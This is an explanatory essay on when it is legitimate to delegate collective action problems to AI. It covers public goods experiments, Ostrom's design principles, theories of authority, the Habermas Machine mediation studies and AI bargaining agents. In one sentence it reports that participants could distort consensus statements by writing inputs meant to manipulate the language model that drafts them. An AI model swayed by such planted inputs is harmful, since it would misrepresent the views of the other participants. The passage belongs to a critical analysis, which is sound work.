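# Delegating Unsolved Collective Action Problems to AI: When Is It Legitimate?

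## Why collective action fails and what makes authority legitimate

A collective action problem arises when each party does better by not contributing, though all would be better off if everyone contributed. Overfishing is a standard example. Each crew gains from another day at sea, but all crews share the loss when the stock shrinks. States face the same problem in cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and neighbours can face it with vaccination. Societies have used customs, contracts, taxes, treaties and police to address these problems, but many remain unsolved. Some people now propose delegating part of this work to AI systems, which would mediate between the parties, bargain on their behalf, divide a shared resource, or catch and penalise rule-breakers.

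In any such arrangement, those who hold the power to advise, decide or act delegate it to another party on terms they set. Whether the delegation will work depends on why the parties failed to cooperate. A better forecast, for example, does little for people who already know the facts but distrust each other. The delegation's legitimacy depends on who has the right to decide for others, and a system can work well without having that right.

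### A game with four players

Economists study collective action with the public goods game, in which players choose how much to put in a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among them. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran it with groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round, chose how many to put in the pot, and kept the rest. The pot was multiplied by 1.6 and divided by four, so each player received 0.4 tokens for every token in it.

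If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens, grows to 128, and each player ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. Now let one player hold back while the other three contribute. The pot holds 60 tokens, grows to 96 and pays 24 to everyone, including the player who kept 20. That player ends with 44 and the other three with 24. Free riding is the name for this: enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. The same arithmetic covers every case in which players give all or nothing:

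| Number of the other three who contribute | Player's total after contributing 20 | Player's total after keeping 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Keeping the tokens leaves a player 12 better off in every row. A player who contributes *g* tokens ends with 20 − *g* + 0.4*G*, where *G* is the sum of all four contributions. For each token contributed, the player gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6. The other three players also get 0.4 each, so the group as a whole gains 0.6. The dilemma arises whenever a contributed token returns less than 1 to the contributor and more than 1 to the whole group. Game theorists call free riding a dominant strategy because it is a selfish player's best choice whatever the others do.

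Fehr and Gächter's players knew the game would last ten rounds. In the final round of the games without punishment, 53 to 75 percent of them contributed nothing and the rest contributed little. That is close to what the arithmetic implies for selfish people. Players in other experiments contributed much more. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 7,100 online participants that varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size (2 to 20 players), length (1 to 30 rounds) and whether players could chat. In the games without punishment, players still contributed 73 percent of their tokens on average.

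The two figures conflict less than they seem to. The 73 percent is an average over all rounds of games with widely varying rules, including some with a chat window and some in which the tokens started out in the pot. Fehr and Gächter's figure comes from the last round of an anonymous game without talk. Cooperation usually declines over the rounds when players cannot sanction each other, though not always smoothly. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024), contributions in such groups fell at first, recovered about halfway through 40 rounds, and then fell again. People cooperate more than they would if they were purely self-interested, but how long they keep it up depends a good deal on the rules.

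### Hardin's remedy and Ostrom's evidence

The best-known argument for outside control comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who described "the tragedy of the commons" in 1968. A commons is a shared resource, such as a fishery or an aquifer, that is hard to keep people from using and can be used up. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin thought appeals to conscience were useless because people who heeded them would lose out to people who didn't. He proposed private property or coercion, by which he meant taxes and penalties that most of the people affected had agreed to.

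In the four-player game, a coercive remedy is to fine players more than 12 tokens for keeping their 20, which makes contributing the better choice in every row of the table. But someone has to see who kept the tokens and have the power to take them away. Many of Hardin's readers concluded that this had to be the government, because they thought the users of a commons could only destroy it.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent decades showing that people who share a resource often manage it themselves. Real herders, unlike Hardin's, can talk, make rules and watch each other. Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and coded those with enough detail, which left 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish in a given place and how; the other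 11 had no organisation at all. Of the 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well. In data from Nepal, which eventually covered 229 irrigation systems, farmer-run canals were also in better repair, delivered water more evenly and produced more rice than government-run ones. Nobody assigned canals to farmers or officials at random, so farmers may have kept the ones that were easier to run, although the analysis did adjust for differences in terrain and environment.

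Laboratory work fills part of that gap. Ostrom, with Roy Gardner and James Walker, gave eight participants tokens to split between a safe investment and a shared pool whose return fell as more tokens went in. The group would earn the most with 36 tokens in the pool, but the predicted total if everyone played selfishly was 64. Participants who could not talk put in more than 64. Returns rose sharply after face-to-face discussion, even though promises were not binding and standard game theory predicted that talking would make no difference. Groups that could talk and chose to adopt their own system of fines did best, earning 90 percent of the possible maximum even after paying the fines.

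Ostrom looked for particular rules that successful commons shared and found none; the rules varied too much from place to place. What the long-lived institutions had in common was more general, and she set it out as eight design principles:

- Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people's costs are in proportion to their benefits.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
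- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
- Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
- The government recognises their right to make their own rules.
- Where the resource belongs to a larger system, bodies at several levels each govern a part of it.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, reviewed 91 studies testing Ostrom's design principles and judged the principles well supported. In *Designing effective land management programmes for both people and the environment* (2025), the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), a research funder, reviewed 60 land programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Decentralised management, which hands land management to local people, had the strongest record, with more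 investment in forests, better governance of the resource and higher incomes. The reviewers found no statistically significant effect on other longer-term environmental outcomes, but they could easily have missed one because most of their analyses pooled fewer than ten programmes. The programmes are also an imperfect test of Ostrom's claim, because transferring a forest from a ministry to a village does not in itself create the kind of institution that irrigators build over generations.

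Local control also doesn't guarantee that everybody has a say. In *How rules shape participation in communal resource management decisions*, Hayes, Murtinho and colleagues (2025) accept that including resource users often improves conservation, then examine who actually takes part in a community's decisions and how. In Namibia's Kwandu Conservancy, one of the cases in 3ie's review, voters often passed over women for positions with a stipend.

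Ostrom showed that Hardin was wrong in some cases, but not in all. Her own experiments support his pessimism when people are strangers and cannot communicate, and the people who share the atmosphere are much closer to that condition than those who share a village canal. Her work matters here mainly because it shows that the alternative to an AI manager may be a working local institution rather than a ruined commons, and rules from outside can weaken the voluntary cooperation that already exists, an effect economists call crowding out.

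### Five causes of failure

In the public goods game, cooperation fails only because the payoffs reward free riding and nothing holds the players to a better plan. Outside the laboratory, several different obstacles can cause the same failure, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

Collective action sometimes fails because the parties lack information. Fishers who do not know how many fish are left cannot settle on a safe catch, however much they trust each other. *Collective action and cooperation among users of common-pool resources* summarises an online experiment by Chengyi Tu, Paolo D'Odorico and colleagues, in which players repeatedly chose how much of a shared resource to extract while watching its level and their neighbours' behaviour. This information helped but was not sufficient. Players adjusted their harvest as the resource ran down, but they cooperated only when the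 game rewarded a shared goal, and in short games they stayed greedy.

Bargaining itself takes effort, and more of it in larger groups. A group of four contains six pairs who may need to come to terms, and a group of 200 contains 19,900. Meetings take time, drafts need repeated revision, and one holdout can delay everyone. Economists call these burdens transaction costs. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Christoph Engel (2026) argues that AI drastically reduces them in politics by making it far easier to mobilise and organise people. He expects this to help citizens whom the existing parties neglect, but also to make party systems less stable. Engel argues for these effects and does not measure them, but the second matters here because easier organising helps people who want to block an agreement as much as people who want to reach one.

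Cooperation can also fail because nobody can enforce promises. Suppose the four players meet beforehand and each promises to contribute 20. Back at their separate screens, each still earns 12 more by keeping the tokens. A promise changes that calculation only if breaking it hurts the player, whether through a fine, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. Ostrom's participants often kept their word without any fines, but they had met face to face. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collective decisions for a planet under pressure* (2025) lists anonymity and the lack of effective enforcement among the reasons cooperation becomes hard in large groups.

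Conflict over who pays can block a deal that every party would prefer to no deal. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and need exactly 60 in the pot to fund a project. Each could give 15 and end with 29, or three could give 20 and end with 24 while the fourth gives nothing and ends with 44. Both plans leave the group with 116 tokens in total and every player with more than 20. The players can still fail to agree, because each wants to be the one who gives nothing. Real cases are seldom so symmetrical. Engel points out that a social problem usually has more than one solution, that different solutions favour different groups, and that a well-organised group may press the government for the solution it prefers while the government hides this. In Tanzania's Joint Forest Management programme, many people benefited from the forest, but villagers bore much of the burden. 3ie reports that conservation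 rules cut them off from resources they lived on, and that they received no compensation for crops that wild animals destroyed.

The hardest obstacle is disagreement about the goal, which the game leaves out because everyone is paid in the same tokens. In a real fishery, some people want the largest catch over the next decade, some want to keep jobs in the village, and some want the reef left alone. A perfect estimate of the fish stock would not settle their disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) begins with the point that people disagree so widely about what their shared problems are, and how to solve them, that it is hard for them to respond together without some authority to coordinate them. The Stockholm Resilience Centre ends a largely hopeful survey of AI models and decision tools with a similar warning that climate and sustainability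 questions involve value judgements, inequalities and disputes over distribution, and that using AI properly does not guarantee that a decision will follow.

These causes tend to occur together. A state that expects to pay in proportion to its emissions has a reason to misreport them, so a dispute over cost leads to a lack of reliable information. The causes are still worth separating, and later sections discuss which of them each use of AI addresses. When parties share a goal and have agreed on how to split the cost, a system that informs them, speeds up their negotiations or enforces their commitments helps them do what they already want. When they disagree about the goal or how to split the cost, somebody has to choose between their positions, and having more computing power does not give a system the right to make that choice.

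### From advice to enforcement

The more power an AI system receives, the more legitimacy it needs. A fishery can illustrate the four degrees of delegation.

At the lowest degree of delegation, AI advises. It estimates the fish stock and forecasts how various catches would affect it, and the fishers decide how to use that information. At the next degree, AI drafts a schedule of quotas, which takes effect only if the fishers adopt it, with or without amendments. At the third, AI decides subject to veto, so the schedule takes effect unless the fishers block it within a set period, such as two weeks. At the highest degree, AI decides and enforces. It sets the quotas and suspends the licence of any boat that exceeds its share, and the fishers can only appeal afterwards or withdraw the power altogether.

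The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a theoretical authority gives people reasons to believe something, as a doctor does with a diagnosis, while a practical authority issues directives that give them reasons to act. An AI adviser claims at most theoretical authority. A system that sets binding quotas claims practical authority, which needs a different kind of justification. A record of accurate forecasts is a reason to believe the next forecast, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to stay in port. Drafting is harder to classify, because the fishers still make the decision but whoever writes the text has a large part in choosing which options reach the vote.

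The practical difference between letting the system draft and letting it decide subject to veto is what happens when people do nothing. If the fishers are too busy, divided or bored to respond, a draft lapses, whereas a decision takes effect unless they veto it. People can also have delegated more than the formal arrangement suggests. A harbour office that follows the system's advice every time is in effect letting it decide.

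### What makes authority legitimate

"Legitimate" has two meanings. A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide for others, whether or not they believe it does. It has perceived legitimacy if the people it governs believe it has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that social theorists after Max Weber often call a government legitimate when its citizens largely accept its authority, whereas most political philosophers would say only that such a government has authority in fact and would still ask whether it ought to. Either kind of legitimacy can exist without the other, since people may accept a fraud or distrust a rightful authority. A poll finding that most fishers trusted an AI system to set quotas would be evidence of perceived legitimacy, but it would not settle whether the system had the right to set them.

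Perceived legitimacy depends on more than performance. Engel observes that the public may never learn of good government or may not notice bad government. He reads the research on compliance as showing that people obey most rules mainly because of how officials or courts have treated them or someone close to them.

Political scientists also sort legitimacy by its source. Input legitimacy comes from people's say in a decision, process legitimacy from how the decision is made, and output legitimacy from how well it turns out. Fritz Scharpf developed the contrast between input and output largely to make sense of the European Union. Voters had only indirect influence over the EU, but its defenders could point to results such as the common market. Vivien Schmidt added process legitimacy, which she called "throughput". In the fishery, a vote on the AI's goals would supply input legitimacy. Open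 records and a hearing for anyone who objects would supply process legitimacy, and a recovering fish stock would supply output legitimacy.

It is unclear how far people value a say for its own sake. Engel, Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale tested this in a laboratory. Participants earned money from a tedious task and owed 30 percent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. By default a random draw picked the recipient, but participants could pay to switch to a regime that gave their votes some weight. The more influence a regime offered, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. Most believed, correctly, that the other participants would choose recipients they themselves found acceptable. The experimenters concluded that people had wanted a say as a means of getting the result they liked, which makes the findings weaker support for input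 legitimacy than they first appear. The setting favoured that conclusion, since participants mostly approved of each other's choices. The experiment does not show whether people would give up their say to a system with good results when they disagree about which results are good, as they do in most cases where delegation is proposed.

Philosophers have offered several accounts of where the right to rule comes from, and three matter most for delegation to AI. On the consent account, which goes back to John Locke, people are by nature free of anyone else's commands and become subject to them only by agreeing. Fishers who sign a contract to obey an AI's quotas would give it authority over themselves but nobody else. However, hardly anyone has explicitly consented to the state they live under. Locke answered that people can consent tacitly, and later writers have counted continuing to live in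 a country as tacit consent. David Hume objected that most people cannot afford to leave, and compared them to someone carried aboard a ship who can escape the captain's orders only by jumping into the sea. Collective action problems make the difficulty worse, because a person may refuse consent in order to free ride.

According to the philosopher Joseph Raz's service account, a body has authority over people, roughly, if they will act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. An AI system might pass that test when it sets safe catch levels for a fishery but fail it when it decides who deserves the largest share of the catch.

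Democratic accounts of authority start from disagreement. People who share a territory, a body of law or a fishing ground cannot all have their way, so the fair course is to decide by a procedure that gives everyone an equal say. Those who lose the vote still have a duty to comply, because anyone who defies the result claims a greater say than everyone else has. Democratic theorists such as Thomas Christiano locate this authority in the elected assembly and treat the executive and the courts largely as its instruments. An AI system that enforces quotas the fishers have voted for could perhaps be another such instrument, but one that chose the fishery's aims would be taking over the assembly's role.

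## AI mediators that draft agreements for groups

An AI mediator drafts a text to help people reach an agreement, but it cannot impose one, so the decision stays with the people concerned. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

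The results are a starting point because they come from data collected in 2023 with a language model from 2022. Since then, critics have disputed whether the procedure counts as deliberation, survey researchers have asked whether people would take part in it, and governments have begun to use related tools.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The system works like a mediator who shuttles between parties in separate rooms, a method mediators call caucusing. The participants, usually five to a group, never talk to each other. They spend about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

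1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion in private, in 10 to 200 words.
2. The system turns the opinions into several candidate "group statements". There were four in the trial that *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes.
3. The participants rate and rank the candidates, and a ranked vote picks the winner.
4. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner, and the system drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account.
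5. The participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the best revised statement and the best original one.

Two language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, do the drafting. The larger one writes 16 drafts. The smaller one predicts how each participant would rank them, given what that person wrote. The developers trained the smaller model on earlier participants' rankings, which they broke down into pairs of statements and fitted with a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. Each draft receives a score *r* for each person, and the probability that the person prefers draft *a* to draft *b* is

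e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If *a* leads by one point, it is 73 percent.

The system then runs a simulated election, counting the predicted rankings as ballots of equal weight. It uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs, so that near-identical drafts do not split the vote. Suppose three of five fishers want a spring closure and two want wider nets. Three drafts propose the closure in slightly different words, and one proposes wider nets. If each fisher had a single vote, the closure's supporters might split their votes among the three versions, and the draft on nets would win with two votes. When compared in pairs, every version of the closure beats the draft on nets by three to two.

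*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper by the system's developers, credits this simulated election, more than any other part of the system, with producing statements that groups endorse. The system also has the most influence over the outcome at this stage, because it writes 64 drafts and uses predicted votes to discard all but four before anyone has read them. The developers warn that language models may misjudge the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. The group's ranked vote on the remaining drafts can correct such an error only if those people like at least one of the four.

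### What the experiments found

To compare the system with human mediators, the developers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators were trained and earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the human and one from the AI, and preferred the AI's 56 percent of the time. The lead was modest, the human mediators were not professionals, and neither side's statements went through a round of critiques. The AI's statements averaged 126 words and the humans' averaged 105. Participants liked longer statements, but they endorsed the AI's more strongly even after an adjustment for length.

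A separate panel of 155 raters judged the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel's ratings showed no statistically significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions, whether they included the minority's view, or how polarising they were. Some later accounts overstate these results. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), for instance, says the AI's statements reflected minorities better and used less polarising language. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the system wrote a statement in seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

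In three experiments with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. This may have been because people prefer whatever they have just worked on, so the developers ran another 50 groups in which some of the revised statements came from a version of the system that had not received the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

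The developers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group in the minority on an issue from the percentage in the majority. A three-to-two split scores 20, a four-to-one split scores 60, and unanimity scores 100. After discussions with the Habermas Machine, the score rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides moves the score by 40, so this rise is roughly equivalent to one person switching to the majority in every five discussions. In one of the three experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Participants said their own view had not changed in 60 percent of rounds and had moved closer to the group's in 30 percent.

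Another 372 participants read and rated each other's written opinions without seeing any group statement, and their groups ended as divided as they began. This suggests that learning what others think is not enough to make people converge. Tessler and colleagues describe this as a direct exchange of views, but the participants could not answer each other, so the comparison does not show that the system does better than a conversation. It is also unclear whether the effect is due to AI. In rounds where the human mediator's statement won, groups converged by a similar amount, and the developers suggest that the caucus procedure itself may be the cause.

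Minority views fared better in the text than in the voting. About 77 percent of the rounds began with some disagreement. The developers used a program that turns text into numbers to place each opinion and each group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then treated a statement's position as a weighted average:

statement = *w* × minority position + (1 − *w*) × majority position.

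In the original statements *w* was 0.29, which matched the minority's average share of the group. In the revised statements it was 0.36, so the critiques had pulled the text towards the minority. But on balance people's opinions moved towards the majority, which gained members in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, compared with 20 to 26 percent for the minority. The text measure is also crude. Its scores for participants' own opinions account for only about 41 percent of the variation in the positions they reported. It measures only where a statement falls between yes and no, so a statement could fall in the right place and still leave out the minority's reasons.

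### A citizens' assembly without experts

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the wider population, who study an issue and make recommendations. For a virtual version, the developers worked with the Sortition Foundation, which specialises in such selections, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the developers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five:

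| Position | Agreed before (%) | Agreed after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60 | 75 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39 | 51 |
| Encourage national pride | 42 | 57 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77 | 85 |
| Reach net zero | 75 | 80 |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

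Only one of the nine questions concerned climate, and the evidence on it is weak. The shifts on prisons and asylum were statistically strong, but those on national pride, the minimum wage and net zero barely passed the usual significance threshold. If no views had changed and the nine tests were independent, there would still be a 37 percent chance that at least one would pass by chance. Three-quarters of the participants supported net zero from the start, so there was little disagreement to resolve.

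When many groups' views shift in the same direction, the AI mediator may be the cause. The developers tested whether groups shifted further towards a position when the system's statements favoured it, and found no significant link. This is somewhat reassuring, but a test on one small assembly could easily miss a weak influence. The assembly also skipped the usual stage in which participants question experts.

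### What remained untested

None of these agreements bound anyone. A participant who endorsed a statement in favour of net zero did not have to pay more for heating, and no government had promised to act on the result. This is like asking the players in the public goods game whether the group should fill the pot, then ending the session before anyone contributes. The last measurement came straight after the discussion, so the experiments do not show whether people kept their new opinions or acted on them.

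Low stakes also matter because people who gain nothing from the outcome have little reason to misrepresent what they want. A state negotiating its share of emissions cuts has a strong reason to, and a system that drafts from written opinions treats those opinions as sincere. Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that strategic participants could skew the statement and that some might learn how through repeated use. They leave open whether people would take part in good faith when real political interests were at stake. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* examines a related danger, in which participants distort a consensus statement by writing contributions designed to manipulate the language model that reads them.

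The conditions were favourable in other ways too. The developers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. The system did not check facts, so a misinformed group could receive a well-written but inaccurate statement. All the participants lived in one country, and at most five people in each group contributed opinions.

The main attraction of AI mediation is that it could work for larger groups, because a human can read five opinions but not a thousand. Tessler, Evans and colleagues worry that a single statement meant to please a thousand people could be short and bland, and that nobody could easily check it against all their opinions. They propose drafting statements in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would draft a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for the whole group. Residents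 could inspect the text at every layer and see where their point was dropped. The proposal still needs testing with real groups.

### Endorsement and the exchange of reasons

Habermas's theory of communicative action concerns how people coordinate by giving each other reasons. In *Reason and Communication* (2026), Fuchs describes Habermas's public sphere as a place where this kind of reasoning comes into conflict with instrumental reason, which is concerned only with how to achieve a given end. Critics of the Habermas Machine argue that it uses instrumental reason, since it treats people's preferences as given and searches for the text that best satisfies them.

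The political theorist Nicolás Palomo Hernández makes the fullest case against the Habermas Machine in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025). In his reading, Habermas wants people to enter a discussion willing to reach agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their position. This willingness is a condition of the discussion, not its goal, so a good discussion may end in disagreement, and any result stays open to challenge. He argues that the Habermas Machine reverses this by making agreement the product. Participants write and vote alone, and nobody has to defend a view to someone who rejects it. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025) also questions the nature of the agreement such a system generates.

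Suppose two crews in the fishery oppose a spring closure because they have loan payments due in April. In a meeting, someone might ask about the loans, doubt the story, or offer to lend the crews money until summer. With an AI mediator, the crews would mention the loans in a written critique, and the mediator might add a line to the revised statement about supporting crews in financial difficulty. Everyone could endorse that line without learning who is in difficulty or what support would cost.

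Henrik Skaug Sætra adds in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that the friction the system removes is useful. People who argue face to face can come to respect or trust an opponent, and the 2024 experiments did not measure whether participants' attitudes to each other changed. Those attitudes matter more for collective action than for opinion research, because people who share a fishery have to rely on each other after the meeting ends.

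Palomo Hernández objects that the designers and an AI chose the questions, but he grants that a group could use the tool on its own questions. His charge that the system maximises total satisfaction fits the 2022 predecessor, which added up predicted levels of agreement, better than the 2024 version, which counts rankings. His objection to the ending is stronger, because a ranked vote always produces a winner, even if every participant dislikes all the options. An organiser therefore has to check how strongly people endorsed the winning statement before calling it an agreement.

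Habermas told the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name apparently served to promote their project, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025). Google DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name in future.

The system's developers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, say they intend it to find common ground, not to make binding policy. They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, whether or not they personally believe it. A group statement can therefore record both agreement and disagreement, and can set the agenda for a later negotiation or vote. The developers accept that private mediation may lose the trust and empathy that people build in person, but argue that it also frees participants from pressure to say what others want to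 hear. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the result and almost never felt pushed towards a view. The developers also note that small face-to-face meetings leave people out.

This answers the charge that the system ends politics, provided that organisers treat its statements as drafts. It does less to answer the complaint about reasons, because the system selects drafts by how highly it predicts participants will rank them. An honest record of disagreement therefore reaches the group only when the model predicts that people will prefer it to a smoother text. *Agora* (2026) describes a different approach, in which people practise finding consensus with AI-generated characters based on real human views. The AI helps them practise, but they find the common ground themselves.

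### Whether people will take part

The participants in the 2024 experiments knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, but they had signed up for a paid study. The wider public may be less willing to take part. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, selected to match the adult population. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in organising a public discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to humans, then asked how interested the respondent would be in taking part.

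Respondents were less interested when AI did the work, by 0.30 points on a scale that averaged 3.95. They also expected a worse discussion, by 0.29 points on an index that averaged 4.16. The researchers call this the AI penalty. It is small, about 15 percent of a standard deviation for interest and 22 percent for quality, but it was noticeable for an AI mediator's main tasks, such as summarising content, structuring arguments and combining opinions. Respondents minded much less when AI checked facts, although the researchers thought AI was worse at that.

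The penalty also varied with people's views of AI. Those who saw large benefits in AI, or thought it could have a personality or morals, showed little or no penalty, while those who saw large risks were the most put off. If the same pattern held in practice, a discussion run by AI would lose the people most likely to object to AI, and its input legitimacy would suffer even if the resulting text were fair to everyone who took part. The February 2025 survey measured only what people said they would do when asked about a hypothetical session, and attitudes may have changed since.

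*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) found that participants in live group discussions felt about as satisfied and as heard with an AI facilitator as without one. Groups of three discussed how to divide money between charities, some with an AI facilitator and others with none. Average satisfaction was 4.5 with each of two styles of AI facilitation and 4.5 without any. The average rating for feeling heard by the others was 4.4 with the AI and 4.5 without. Facilitating a live chat is a different job from drafting statements in private, but the result is a reason not to assume that groups feel better served when AI joins them.

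### Public consultations and peace dialogues

Governments have mostly used AI for the simpler task of sorting and summarising what large numbers of people write. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes several cases. The state programme Engaged California first used such tools to gather residents' views on rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires of 2025. The city of Fort Collins in Colorado used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses on a disputed land-use question, more than its staff could have handled unaided. Taiwan's vTaiwan programme uses Polis, an open-source tool that maps clusters of opinion from people's votes on short statements.

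Unlike an agreement, a summary of comments doesn't need anyone's acceptance. The Habermas Machine's critique round lets the minority object, and the measured weight of minority views rose after it. A consultation that goes straight from comments to a report lacks that check. Weinberg warns that AI summaries tend to understate disagreement and omit uncommon views. In his hypothetical example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan raise a problem for one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might put those 200 under a general heading about community impact, and neither the residents nor the organisers would notice. Weinberg recommends showing participants how the system classified their contributions and letting them report mistakes. He thinks the software is already good enough, and that the weakness is that public bodies lack the staff, contracts and audit powers to supervise its suppliers.

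AI has also assisted dialogues between Israelis and Palestinians, where the stakes are much higher. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* cites work in which language models cut the time needed from months to hours, and in which 84 to 96 percent agreed on statements such as a call for an immediate ceasefire and the release of hostages. Ordinary people on two sides of a war can therefore accept the same statement. But the people who agreed did not command the forces or hold the hostages, and their agreement did not bind those who did.

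This gap between participants and decision-makers is close to an objection in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo, 2025), which argues that technological fixes for small citizens' panels distract from mass politics and from collective actors. In a collective action problem, unions, parties and fishing cooperatives are often the bodies that can make their members carry out a deal, and a procedure that takes in only individual opinions excludes them.

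### Which obstacles a mediator can remove

The best-supported benefit of AI mediators is that they reduce the work of bargaining. A system that drafts an acceptable text in seconds saves a group many rounds of redrafting. However, most of the work saved is the mediator's. As *Habermolt* (2026) points out, participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, which is one reason some people propose letting AI delegates deliberate for them.

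A mediator can also supply missing information about what the other parties want and which terms they might accept. Fishers who wrongly believe that everyone else opposes a closure could learn otherwise from a group statement, though they would not learn how many fish are left.

The experiments offer little guidance on who pays, because the participants were not dividing a cost. A mediator might find a split that each party would accept. But when each party wants to be the one who gives nothing, a better draft does not change the payoffs. A party that understands the system also has a reason to overstate its objections.

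A mediator also doesn't enforce the agreements it drafts. Ostrom's participants often kept promises that nobody could enforce, but they had made them face to face. The Habermas Machine keeps participants apart, so researchers would need to test separately whether people keep agreements made through it, by having a group use the system to reach an agreement and then play a collective action game for real money.

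Disagreement about goals shrank by only about eight points on a 100-point scale in the experiments. Even in the experiment where unanimity rose most clearly, more than 60 percent of the groups ended with someone on the other side or undecided. The statement could help such a group see what it still disagreed about, but to act, the group would need a vote or some other procedure that the losing side had reason to accept.

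## AI agents that bargain on each person's behalf

An AI mediator can improve the wording of an agreement, but it doesn't change each member's payoffs. An agent that bargains for one person can offer or accept money, so it can compensate a party that would otherwise lose from the deal. Some researchers think AI agents could strike millions of such bargains and settle many conflicts that now go to a regulator or stay unresolved. Their argument starts from the Coase theorem in economics.

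### A smokehouse and ten neighbours

Suppose a fish smokehouse stands beside ten homes. Its smoke causes each household £100 of harm a year, or £1,000 in total, and a filter that stops the smoke costs £590 a year.

The law determines who pays, but whether the smoke continues depends on the costs and benefits. If the residents have a legal right to clean air, the smokehouse fits the filter because that is cheaper than paying £1,000 in compensation. If the smokehouse has a right to smoke, the residents can offer it £700, or £70 each, to fit the filter. The smokehouse makes £110 on the deal and each household is £30 better off. If the filter cost £1,400, the smoke would continue in both cases, and residents with a right to clean air would receive compensation.

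*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives a modern statement of the theorem: voluntary bargaining leads to an efficient outcome if property rights are well defined and perfectly enforced, everyone has complete information, and negotiation costs nothing. An outcome is efficient if no other arrangement would give the parties more in total. Medema (2020) points out that some economists accept versions of the theorem that others consider demonstrably false.

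Negotiation has transaction costs. When the smokehouse holds the right, the filter is worth £410 more to the residents than it costs. If the transaction costs exceed £410, the residents will put up with the smoke.

### Proposals for cheap bargaining

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI agents could remove most of these costs. Each person would have an agent that learned their preferences through conversation and negotiated for them in the background. A household with an asthmatic child would set a high "clean air fee" for diesel trucks on its street. A delivery company's agent would compare the fee with the cost of a detour, then either pay it or take the detour. If a neighbour in labour needed the fastest route to hospital, the other agents would drop the price. Krier would use prices mainly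 for commercial matters, and equal votes for questions such as the character of a neighbourhood.

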